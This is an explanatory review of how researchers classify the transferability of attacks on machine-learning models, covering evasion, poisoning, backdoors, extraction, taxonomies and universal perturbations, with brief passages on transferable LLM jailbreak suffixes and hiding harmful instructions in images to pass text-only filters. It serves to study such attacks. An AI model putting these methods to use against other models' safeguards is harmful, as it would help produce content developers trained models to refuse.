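# Taxonomies of Attack Transferability in Machine Learning

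## What does it mean for an attack to transfer?

People attack machine-learning models to make them err, to copy them, or to learn things that the owners meant to keep private. An attack transfers when it also works on something the attacker did not make it for. For example, if someone alters a photograph until one image classifier mislabels it, a second classifier that other people trained on different data will often mislabel it too.

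Most measurements of transfer use altered images of this kind, but the schemes for classifying transfer also cover other attacks. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of the subject, reviews seven types of attack.

### Seven types of attack

An evasion attack alters a model's input without changing the model. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign doctored so that a vision model misreads it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation.

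Two other types of attack act earlier, on the training data. In data poisoning, the attacker slips bad samples into the training set, which makes the model perform worse in ordinary use. For example, a seller might plant fake ratings so that a shop's recommendation system learns the wrong preferences. In a backdoor attack, the attacker's samples teach the model to produce a chosen output when a chosen trigger appears, but the model otherwise works normally. A face-recognition lock with a backdoor would still admit the right people, but it would also admit anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses.

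The remaining four attacks extract information. In model theft, an attacker sends many images to a paid classifier and trains a copy on its answers. Model inversion reconstructs training data from the model, such as the face of a person whose photographs the developers used. Membership inference determines only whether the training data included a given record, such as one patient's record in a hospital's model. A side-channel attack uses information that a device leaks indirectly through its timing, power draw or sound. For example, a system called VoiceListener recovers speech from the readings of a device's motion sensors.

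Wang, Zhou and colleagues list "transferable attack" as a separate type in their table of attacks, but describe it as a "meta-concept" in the text. The description in the text is more accurate, because any of the other seven types can transfer or fail to. What counts as success also depends on the type. An evasion attack succeeds when the model gives a wrong answer, while a membership inference attack succeeds when the attacker guesses correctly.

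### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker, unlike a black-box attacker, can see the target model's parameters and gradients. The gradient used here has one number per pixel, which gives the effect on the model's error of making that pixel slightly brighter. These numbers tell the attacker whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and many changes too small for a person to notice can together change the model's answer.

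Beyond that, papers use "black-box" loosely. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term for attackers who can observe only the model's outputs. Goodfellow uses it for attackers with no information, and objects that papers apply it to many degrees of partial access. For example, an attacker may know the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) but not the parameters, or may be able to send test inputs and read the answers, with or without probabilities. Two "black-box" results can therefore assume attackers with very different knowledge.

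Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back from the target. Some attacks use the target's numerical scores, and others use only its final label. A transfer attack needs no reply, which is why transfer matters so much to an attacker who cannot see the target. The attacker uses white-box methods to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a stand-in under their own control, then submits the perturbed image to the target.

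How well an attack transfers depends a good deal on the quality of the surrogate model. Goodfellow says that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data relies partly on luck. An attacker who can query the target can instead train the surrogate to imitate its answers, which makes model theft the first stage of an evasion attack. The attack transfers better as the imitation improves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that Papernot and colleagues did this to machine-learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

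An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor guide to its success on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues altered 1,000 images using the network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. A standard attack that adjusts each image in ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, but it fooled the network VGG-16 on 36.5% and ViT, a network with a quite different design, on 7.5%. A cruder version that takes a single large step fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of the images, but it did better than the ten-step version on the other two networks, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6% and ViT on 11.9%.

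### From first observations to a definition

Researchers observed transfer before anyone used it as an attack strategy. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described tiny, computed changes to an image that made a neural network misclassify it. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing the paper, credits them with first observing that such images also fool other networks. Those networks could have a different number of layers or be trained on a different part of the data. Liu and colleagues note that these transfer tests used only MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits.

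*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then introduced a much faster way of making the images (the single-step attack above) and proposed that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar functions. One of its MNIST results also shows that transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network caused an error rate of 19.6% on a network hardened by including adversarial examples in its training, while examples made on the hardened network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the ordinary one.

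Transfer is thus a relation between an ordered pair, the source that the attacker made the attack on and the target that the attacker then uses it against. Both were models in the experiments so far, but they need not be. If someone computes a perturbation for one photograph and adds it to another, the first photograph is the source and the second is the target, even if the model stays the same.

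A dimension is one respect in which source and target can differ. Definitions of transferability vary in how many dimensions they include. Wiyatno and colleagues include only a change of model. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, adds changes of task and dataset. Wang, Zhou and colleagues include six dimensions: instance, domain, modality, model, task and hardware. Source and target can differ in several dimensions at once. For example, a commercial image service is likely to differ from an attacker's surrogate in architecture, training data and the labels it can return.

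### Counting successes

The usual measure of transfer is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. This rate depends heavily on which inputs are included in the denominator.

Take a surrogate, a target, and 900 images that both classify correctly. The attacker uses the surrogate to alter all 900. Of the altered images 810 fool the surrogate, and 405 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate is 405/900, or 45%, over all the images, and 405/810, or 50%, over the images that fooled the surrogate. Neither figure is wrong. The second suits an attacker who checks each image on the surrogate first and throws the failures away, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) turns it into a formal definition. Write F for the surrogate, G for the target, y for the correct label of an input x, and A(x) for the altered input. The transferability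 rate is then the conditional probability

P[ G(A(x)) ≠ y | F(x) = G(x) = y and F(A(x)) ≠ y ].

The conditions to the right of the bar restrict the denominator to cases where both models were right about the original and the alteration worked on the surrogate.

Wang, Ge and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples and count every error by the target, whether or not the surrogate erred too. That changes the numerator as well, because an altered image that failed on the surrogate may still fool the target. If 18 of the 90 images that failed on the surrogate fool the target, the target errs on 423 of 900 images, and the rate is 47%. The phrase "all the adversarial examples" is also ambiguous. Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example by the attacker's intention, because if adversarial examples had to cause errors, the error rate on them would always be 100%. The worked example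 contains 900 adversarial examples on his definition, but 810 on a stricter one that requires the image to fool the surrogate.

Now suppose that the 900 images came from a set of 1,000, and that the target gets the other 100 wrong with or without the attack. Over the full set, the altered images produce 523 errors, or 52.3%, but the attack did not cause 100 of them. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) excludes such cases for this reason, calculating its success rate only over the manipulated images that the target detector caught before the attack. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) instead subtracts them by measuring the fall in the target's accuracy, which in the example is 42.3 percentage points, from 90% to 47.7%. The same hypothetical experiment has now produced five defensible figures between 42.3 and 52.3,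 depending on what is measured.

A study that compares several targets must also choose whether they share a denominator. Under the deepfake study's rule, each target has its own. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses one common set, which contains only the inputs that every system in the comparison gets right before the attack. This makes the targets easier to compare. However, adding a system can shrink the set but never enlarge it, and the inputs that remain will tend to be the easy ones.

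The effect can be much larger than in the worked example. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep network and checked how often two simpler models gave the same wrong digit. A linear classifier did so on 54.6% of all the examples that had fooled the deep network, and on 84.6% of those that both models got wrong. For a radial-basis-function network, which gives confident answers only near patterns it has learned, the two figures were 16.0% and 54.3%. The 16.0% largely reflects how rarely this network was fooled, so on its own it would make the network's mistakes look almost unrelated to the deep network's.

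Failures can also inflate a figure. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) examined whether a surrogate can predict which examples will transfer, using surrogates that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Many examples fooled no target, and these raised the rate of agreement between the surrogates. Without them, agreement fell to 27% for attacks aimed at any error and to 14% for attacks aimed at one particular error. Even a carefully defined average transfer rate gives an attacker little help in picking an individual image that will work.

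### Any error, or one chosen error

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. "Targeted" refers here to the chosen answer, although the system under attack is also called the target. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder trying to enter a secure building, who needs the face-recognition system to mistake them for someone with access, not just for another stranger.

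Targeted attacks transfer much less easily than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. With one network as the surrogate, untargeted examples fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the images. For the targeted attacks, they chose a label for each image that was far in meaning from the correct one. The surrogate gave the chosen label every time. The other networks gave it for at most 4% of the images and included it in their five best guesses for at most 10%.

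Part of the reason is that an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels. The rest is how the networks divide the space of possible images. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and plotted the label that each network assigned as they moved away from the original in two directions. The borders of the region with the correct label lay close together in all five networks. Far from the original, the labels differed even among three networks of the same family, and no plot contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. A perturbation that moves an image out of the correct region for one network therefore tends to do so for the others, but the image's new label depends on the network. Networks sometimes share a mistake (the first wrong label along one direction was "orange" for all three of the related networks), but this doesn't help an attacker who needs a different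 label.

Untargeted success is also easier to achieve because a model may misclassify a heavily distorted image even when the attack exploits no subtle weakness. Distortion alone seldom produces one chosen label, which is partly why *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses targeted transfer as a stricter test. Most attacks had a targeted success rate of nearly 0% when each colour value could change by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, so the study recommends a limit of 16 steps for targeted tests.

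An attacker can improve the odds of transfer by making one image work on several surrogates. Liu and colleagues made images using four of their five networks and tested them on the fifth, which gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network they held out. The perturbations were stronger than in the single-surrogate test, although extra strength had not helped when they used only one surrogate. The team then sent images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know, and judged the returned labels by eye. Of 100 targeted images made on several surrogates, 76 received labels unrelated to their true content, but only 18 received a label close to the chosen one.

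## Which taxonomies of transfer have been proposed?

Most early transfer tests used a neural network as the source, the target or both, so they were of little use to an attacker who sends altered images to a commercial service without knowing whether it uses a neural network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) divided transfer into two types to compare a wider range of learning techniques.

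### Within a technique and across techniques

Intra-technique transfer occurs between two models that use the same learning technique but differ in their training data or random initialization. Cross-technique transfer occurs between models that use different techniques. For example, images altered to fool a neural network might also fool a decision tree.

The comparison covered the neural network and four other techniques, all on the MNIST digits. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit, using learned weights, and converts the sums into probabilities. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training images on each side. A decision tree runs a series of yes-or-no tests on the pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image according to the training images most similar to it.

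For the intra-technique test, Papernot and colleagues split the 50,000 training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each technique on each set, which gave 25 models. For every model, they altered 10,000 test images strongly enough to fool that model almost every time, and measured how many of the altered images also fooled the other four models of the same technique. Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with every transfer rate above 94%. The lowest rate for neural networks was 49%. The other three techniques were less vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this may be because support vector machines have a wide gap around their boundaries, while the outputs of decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers change in jumps and so have no useful gradient.

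For the cross-technique test, they trained one model per technique on all 50,000 images and added a sixth target, an ensemble of the five models that votes on the label. Transfer rates ranged from 0.82% to 91.43%, with the highest for images altered to fool logistic regression and then given to the support vector machine. The decision tree was the easiest target overall, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29%, and the neural network was the hardest, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Voting gave only limited protection, since the ensemble still mislabelled 44.14% of the images altered to fool logistic regression.

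Comparing the two tests does not isolate the effect of changing the technique. The models were trained on different images in the first test and on the same images in the second, and the strength of the perturbations also changed. Attack strength varied within the second test too. Papernot and colleagues matched the average size of the perturbations made on the neural network, logistic regression and the support vector machine, but they could not adjust the decision tree attack to match, and its perturbations were less than a tenth as large. A low rate for images made on the decision tree may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a difference between techniques.

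The results still supported the paper's practical claim that an attacker can succeed without knowing which technique the target uses. Papernot and colleagues trained logistic regression surrogates on the answers to only 800 queries and used them to alter images. A classifier hosted by Amazon mislabeled 96.19% of the altered images, and one hosted by Google mislabeled 88.94%. Because the surrogates had learned to imitate their targets, these figures do not measure the effect of cross-technique transfer alone.

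### Three levels of difficulty

*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) gives a separate category to transfer between neural networks with different architectures, the usual case in tests on photographs. Papernot and colleagues had no such category. The 2017 scheme applies only to neural networks and has three levels, ordered from easy to hard. At the first, an attack transfers between networks that share an architecture but have different training data. At the second, it transfers between different architectures trained for the same task. At the third, it transfers between networks trained for different tasks, for example from object detection, which draws a box around each object, to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel.

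Yuan and colleagues knew of no attack that had reached the third level. Several now have, including attacks that researchers built using image classifiers and then ran against object detectors.

Yuan and colleagues state the order of the first two levels as part of a definition and do not test it, and some results point the other way. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments, the transfer rate was close to 49% between some pairs of neural networks trained on different images, but 91.43% from logistic regression to the support vector machine. This comparison is loose, because the latter two models differ in technique and not just in architecture. *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks* (2023) provides more direct evidence from earlier work, in which two standard attacks transferred better in "cross-model" tests than in "cross-training"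 tests. If "cross-training" means a change of training data, this result reverses the order.

The second level is also very broad, covering both networks trained on the same images as the surrogate and networks trained on completely different images. An attacker facing a commercial service would like to know which of these applies, but usually can't find out. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) and *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) sort transfer by what the attacker does not know about the target.

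### Sorting attack methods

By 2023 researchers had published so many techniques for making attacks transfer between models that the techniques needed classifying. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into categories. It defines transfer as fooling a second model with an example that fooled the first, and does not divide transfer itself into kinds.

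Optimisation-based methods calculate a new perturbation for each image, using one or more surrogates. Gu and colleagues divide them by which part of the calculation they change. Some vary the image, for instance by resizing it at random at each step, so that the perturbation does not depend too closely on one surrogate's output for one exact image. Others change the surrogate's internal structure, the quantity that the attacker tries to increase, or the rule for updating the perturbation. Generation-based methods instead train another network to produce perturbations. An earlier version of the survey called the two groups "surrogate model-based" and "generative model-based".

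This classification is useful to someone designing an attack, but a method's category does not show how the source and target differ. For example, Gu and colleagues list Li and colleagues' method, which makes neighbouring parts of a perturbation more alike, among the ways of improving transfer between models. When Li and colleagues tuned the method on many images, it began to produce perturbations that did not depend on the image. These perturbations transferred between inputs as well as between models, but the method's category did not change.

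### From four viewpoints to six dimensions

The November 2023 version of *Beyond Boundaries*, the broad survey by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, reviewed attacks from four "viewpoints" (data, process, model and system). The abstract does not define them, but the words suggest parts of an AI system or stages of an attack rather than ways a source can differ from a target. That version covered only six types of attack, as it did not yet include side-channel attacks. By May 2025, the six dimensions had replaced the four viewpoints.

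In cross-instance transfer, a perturbation made for one input also works on others in the same dataset. The best-known examples are universal perturbations, which are single fixed alterations that cause errors on many images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also put physical attacks in this category. For example, a pattern printed on a T-shirt must keep fooling a detector as the cloth bends and the distance, lighting and camera angle change.

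In the 2025 version, a domain is an application area, a context or a data distribution within one kind of data. A typical cross-domain attack uses a surrogate trained on one dataset, such as the general photographs of ImageNet, to attack a model trained on another, such as a collection of flower photographs. The domains can differ much more than this. Naseer and colleagues used paintings, cartoons or medical images to train a network to generate perturbations that fooled a classifier of ImageNet photographs. Outside image recognition, some recommendation systems use what they learn about people's tastes in one area to make suggestions in another, and Chen and Li showed that poisoned data in the first area can spoil the suggestions in the second.

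A modality is a kind of data, such as images, audio or text, or a kind of sensor. An attacker who has only image models can alter the frames of a video one by one and fool a model that classifies whole videos. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also include single objects that disturb two sensors at once. One research team designed an object that sits on top of a car and interferes with detection in both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser pulses.

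Cross-model transfer, the subject of most of the experiments so far, has two forms in this scheme. In the surrogate-based form, the attacker makes the attack on a stand-in model and uses it against a separately trained one. In the pretraining-based form, the attacker finds or plants a weakness in a pretrained encoder, a large network that other developers adapt, and the weakness carries over into the models they build on it. The distinction is important because surrogate-based transfer relies on learned similarity between two models, while pretraining-based transfer relies on a shared component.

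A cross-task attack was developed for one task, such as classifying images, but also works on a model with another task, such as detecting objects. This dimension includes attacks on steps that come before the model. Many systems shrink an image before analysing it, and an attacker can prepare an image whose content changes completely when it is shrunk. The same image can then mislead systems with different models and tasks, provided they scale images in a similar way.

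Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe cross-hardware attacks as side-channel attacks that use data or physical signals from one device to design and carry out an attack on another. They distinguish three forms. In profiling, the attacker first practises on a device similar to the victim's. For example, the attacker records the similar device's power draw during encryption, trains a model to work out the secret key from the recordings, and then applies the model to the victim's device. Non-profiling attacks use no practice device. In one example, a camera films someone's hands and software infers what they are typing. In signal injection, the attacker sends a physical signal into the target. For example, a sound can disturb a camera's motion sensors, so that the image stabiliser blurs the picture and an object detector fails.

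The survey covers seven types of attack, but its examples are spread unevenly over the six dimensions. All the examples of cross-instance transfer are evasion attacks, while backdoors appear under modality, model and task, and membership inference appears under domain and model. Combinations without examples may be untried, or they may make little sense. Cross-instance model theft, for example, seems hard to define, since the thief wants the whole model and not its answer to one input.

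### How Wang, Zhou and colleagues built the scheme

Wang, Zhou and colleagues searched four academic databases (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Springer and Elsevier) and found over 300 papers, which they filtered by relevance to transfer in at least one of the six dimensions. Six researchers then reviewed the selection for technical relevance, experimental evidence that the attack transferred, and place of publication, giving priority to leading conferences and journals. In describing the search, they do not report how many papers passed the filter or how often the reviewers disagreed.

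This procedure is suitable for illustrating six categories, but it is a weak test of whether they are the right six. The search terms included "cross domain", "cross modality", "cross task" and "cross device", and a paper had to fit one of the dimensions to be kept, so the survey could easily have missed a seventh kind of transfer. Papers also had to show evidence of transfer, which favours successful attacks, so the number of papers in a category doesn't show how often attacks of that kind fail.

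Wang, Zhou and colleagues claim to be the first to unify the concept of transferability across all the major types of attack and kinds of data. Their scheme is broader than the earlier ones. Papernot and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues dealt only with evasion attacks, and Gu and colleagues dealt mainly with evasion attacks on image classifiers.

The scheme can also be used to classify earlier surveys. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang et al., 2021) reviews universal perturbations, which are a form of cross-instance transfer. Gu and colleagues' survey falls under cross-model transfer, though imperfectly, because it also discusses attacks across tasks. Classifying attacks under one scheme does not mean they all transfer for the same reason. Wang, Zhou and colleagues write that transferable attacks exploit shared vulnerabilities and the similar decision boundaries that different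 models tend to learn. That is a reasonable account of a perturbation that fools two classifiers, but a device that leaks its encryption key through its power draw may contain no learned decision boundary.

### Smaller schemes since 2025

Reviews of one kind of system tend to need fewer dimensions. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma et al., 2025) surveys attacks on vision-language models, which process images and text together. It treats transferability as one of four criteria for evaluating an attack, alongside effectiveness, stealth and efficiency, and divides it into transfer across tasks, across models and across inputs.

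The three categories correspond closely to cross-task, cross-model and cross-instance transfer. In cross-task transfer, for example, an attack on image captioning might also work on semantic segmentation. Dai and colleagues describe transfer among inputs as a relatively new area of study. That may be true for vision-language models, but researchers had demonstrated universal perturbations on image classifiers by 2017.

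Dai and colleagues propose measuring each kind of transfer with the same measures they use for effectiveness. This makes the scheme easy to apply, but it also carries over the problems with those measures. They complain that studies define success differently. For example, one study might count any harmful answer, while another counts only answers that contain particular offensive words. Transfer rates from two such studies would not be comparable, even if both measured transfer among models.

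None of the three categories covers modality, which is surprising in a survey of models that handle two kinds of data. The survey describes attackers who put a harmful instruction into an image to get past defences that check only text, and says such attacks "transfer" harm from text to image. This is a different use of the word, because the attacker is choosing another channel into the same model, and an attack made against one target doesn't have to succeed against another.

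In a February 2026 review, Wang, Ge and colleagues sort more than a hundred attacks on image classifiers into six classes. Five resemble groups in Gu and colleagues' survey: attacks that refine the use of gradients, transform the input, change the objective, modify the surrogate model or train a generator. The sixth class contains attacks that combine several surrogates.

An attack's class is a poor guide to how well it will transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested gradient-based attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and found an average success rate of 27.7% for the standard ten-step attack and 67.9% for one of its refinements. Both averages cover the same thirteen systems, which include five defences and the surrogate itself. The benchmark also covers only part of what the six-dimension scheme calls transfer, because it changes the model and its defences but keeps the altered images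 and the task the same.

The review discusses other systems briefly and groups them by field and task, such as face recognition, object detection, text classification and text generation. For large language models, the main concern is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work on several models. In the six-dimension scheme, this is cross-model transfer, but Wang, Ge and colleagues list it under text generation because they group attacks here by the target's task. Text generation is a different task from image classification, but an attack that transfers between language models does not move from one task to another. The review covers attacks that do, called cross-task attacks, separately.

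### The schemes side by side

The same case can fall into different categories in different schemes. For example, an attack might transfer between two networks that have the same architecture but different training images. Papernot and colleagues would call this transfer intra-technique, and Yuan and colleagues would place it in their first level. Wang, Zhou and colleagues would call it cross-model, because their definition covers models with different parameters as well as models with different architectures. If the two sets of images come from different datasets, it is also cross-domain.

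These schemes use the word "domain" inconsistently. In the 2023 version of *Beyond Boundaries*, the domains are image, text, graph, audio and video. The 2025 version calls those modalities and uses "domain" for a narrower category within a modality. Wang, Zhou and colleagues do not always keep to that definition. They also call model inversion cross-domain because it connects the "model domain" with the domain of the training data. Wang, Ge and colleagues use "domains" to include other tasks and other types of system, such as object detection and large language models. A claim that an attack "transfers across domains" could therefore mean that it works on another dataset, another kind of data or another task.

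In the table, a dash means that the scheme has no category for that difference. The words in quotation marks are the schemes' own.

| Scheme | Input | Training data | Model | Task | Kind of data | Device | Meaning of "domain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues (2016) | – | "intra-technique" | "cross-technique" | – | – | – | not a category |
| Yuan and colleagues (2017) | – | first level | second level | third level | – | – | not a category |
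| Gu and colleagues (2023), who sort methods | – | – | part of the definition of transfer | separate discussion | – | – | not a category |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023 version), who use four viewpoints | – | – | – | – | – | – | a kind of data, such as image or audio |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025 version) | "cross-instance" | "cross-domain" if the datasets differ, otherwise "cross-model" | "cross-model" | "cross-task" | "cross-modality" | "cross-hardware" | an application area, context or data distribution within one kind of data |
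| Dai and colleagues (2025) | "among inputs" | – | "among models" | "among tasks" | – | – | not a category |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), who sort methods | – | – | part of the definition of transfer | separate discussion | – | – | a task or type of system, such as object detection or language models |

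## When does one perturbation work on many inputs?

In cross-instance transfer, the model stays the same and only the input changes. Once an attacker has a universal perturbation, they can add it to any new photograph without further computation.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced such patterns for image classifiers. They looked for a single alteration v that meets two conditions:

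size of v ≤ ξ

P[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is an image drawn at random from a large population of natural images, and k(x) is the label that the classifier gives it. ξ limits the size of the perturbation v, and δ is the largest share of images whose label v may leave unchanged. If δ is 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of images.

The second condition compares the model's predictions before and after the perturbation and ignores the correct label. The resulting "fooling rate" is the share of all images whose predicted label changes, so it counts a change as a success even when the perturbation corrects a mistake.

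### Building the perturbation

The method starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. For each image whose label v doesn't already change, it finds the smallest extra change that would change the label, adds it to v, and scales v back if it exceeds the size limit. Each addition can undo earlier successes, so the method passes through the sample repeatedly until v fools a large enough share of the images.

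Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per label, and let it change each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 255. They then tested it on 50,000 images not used to make it. Across six networks, all from 2015 or earlier, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The rates on the original 10,000 images and on the new images never differed by more than two percentage points. A perturbation made from only 500 images, fewer than the number of labels, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

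Training VGG-F further on images carrying ten different universal perturbations helped only a little. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, and after a second round of training the rate was 80.0%.

### Why such a pattern can exist

A universal perturbation is one small pattern that can fool a network on many different images, such as photographs of dogs, lorries and mushrooms. This is not an obvious result, because random noise of the same overall size is much less effective. On the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation fooled 85% of images, while the noise fooled 10%.

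*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* sorts the explanations into a geometric group and a feature group. The geometric explanations start from the decision boundary, the set of possible images for which the model scores two labels equally. The smallest change that alters an image's label moves the image straight towards the nearest part of this boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of this change for many images and found that most of the directions lay close to a small subspace of all possible directions. A random pattern built from the 100 most important directions fooled nearly 38% of new images. That is well above 10% but far below 85%, so shared directions towards the boundary explain only part of the effect.

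Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that the curvature of the decision boundary also helps explain why one perturbation works on many inputs. Moving parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but moving in the same direction can quickly cross a boundary that curves towards the image. If the boundaries around most images curve in the same few directions, one fixed step in such a direction will change most labels.

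They turned this into a theorem. Measure distance so that each image lies 1 unit from its nearest boundary, and suppose that the boundary curves towards the image by at least κ along most directions in a shared set of m dimensions. Then a universal perturbation exists whose size is roughly

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ,

where the first term also carries a constant that depends on δ. More curvature means a smaller perturbation.

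To test the idea, they took a small network that classified CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs with ten labels, and used only 100 images to find the directions in which its boundary curved most on average. Random patterns built from those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The iterative method reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. This is good evidence for the small network. The evidence for ImageNet networks is thinner, mainly plotted cross-sections in which the boundary curves along universal perturbations and looks nearly flat along random directions. The account does explain why retraining helped so little, since the curved directions can be combined into many different patterns, and a network that learns to resist ten of them remains vulnerable to others.

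### The perturbation as a feature

On the rival account, the perturbation is itself a strong feature, meaning a pattern that the network treats as evidence for some label. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores that a network gave to 1,000 labels for an image, a perturbation, and the two added together. With a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", the scores for the combination closely followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the image. In effect, the network treated the image as background noise, although a person would see mostly the image. By contrast, perturbations made for one particular image looked like noise to the network on their own and worked only when added to that image.

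If photographs are just noise to the perturbation, it should hardly matter which ones the attacker uses to build it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet training images with pictures from three other collections, and the attack worked almost as well. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, which counts against the strongest version of the claim, because the background evidently has to resemble real photographs. This result is also expected under the geometric account, if the useful curvature is found near natural images.

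Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined what sort of feature this is. When magnified, their universal perturbations contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as the heads of birds or cats. The attacked network responds strongly to these patterns, but they teach other networks little about the real classes. The team showed this by building training sets in which only a perturbation aimed at the label linked each image to its label, then testing networks trained on them on ordinary photographs from ten classes. Networks trained on universal perturbations got 23.2% right, compared with 74.5% for image-specific perturbations and 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other models than image-specific ones did.

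The curvature and feature accounts are compatible, since curvature describes where the boundary lies and features describe what the network responds to. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Jetley and colleagues that connects the two, in which universal perturbations act as features by exploiting the directions where the boundary is highly curved. The feature account has been more useful to attackers because it suggests that they can craft perturbations without the victim's training data.

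### Perturbations made without the training data

Mopuri and colleagues had already tried this in 2017 without using any images. They computed a pattern that produced as strong a response as possible in every layer of the network, assuming it would drown out the response to any real picture. A later method from the same group first generated artificial images that represented what the network had learned about each class, then optimised the pattern over those images.

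Zhang and colleagues compared fooling rates on the network VGG-16. The first method reached 47.1% and the artificial images reached 71.6%. Their own perturbations reached 92.2% when built on an unrelated photograph collection and 94.3% when built on ImageNet. Papers call the first three methods "data-free", but the most effective of them avoids only the victim's training data and still uses many photographs.

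### Universal triggers for text

Words can't be altered slightly the way pixels can, so a universal attack on a language system adds words to the input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short word sequences that push a model towards a chosen answer when placed before or after any input. For each position in the sequence, they used gradients averaged over a batch of texts to estimate which replacement word would help the attack most.

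Adding the same three words to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another test, models judged whether a second sentence followed from a first. When it did follow, adding any one of the five most effective words reduced the accuracy of three models from about 90% to under 2%. When the second sentence contradicted the first, accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

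The unevenness arises because certain words appear far more often in training sentences with one label than in those with the others, and the triggers were largely words of this kind. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and picked the words with the strongest statistical link to "contradiction", these worked almost as well. This is a simple case of the feature account, since the trigger is a misleading clue that the model learned from its data. In a question-answering task, triggers made the model return an answer chosen by the attackers for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions, but word statistics explained little of that success.

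The early triggers were mostly nonsense, which simple checks can catch, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that look natural to human readers. A later, related attack uses universal suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests, and some of these suffixes also transfer between language models.

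### Patches in the physical world

A printed patch also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the probability in the formula must cover viewing conditions as well as images. The size limit usually applies to the patch's area, not to how much each pixel changes, so people can often see the patch plainly. Its success rate is therefore not comparable with that of a nearly invisible perturbation.

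Park and colleagues' work suggests why an image-specific perturbation would do badly here. When they shifted such perturbations by more than eight pixels, the success rate dropped to the 10% expected by chance. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect. The test was digital and didn't vary the light or angle, but a camera on a moving car shifts the picture by far more than eight pixels.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe two attacks that each handle a different kind of variation. Xiao and colleagues altered the three-dimensional shape of objects, using rendering software that let them calculate how each change would affect the image. The altered shapes still worked when rendered by other software whose settings the attackers did not know. Cheng and colleagues designed a patch against models that estimate distance from a single camera, and it worked on various objects.

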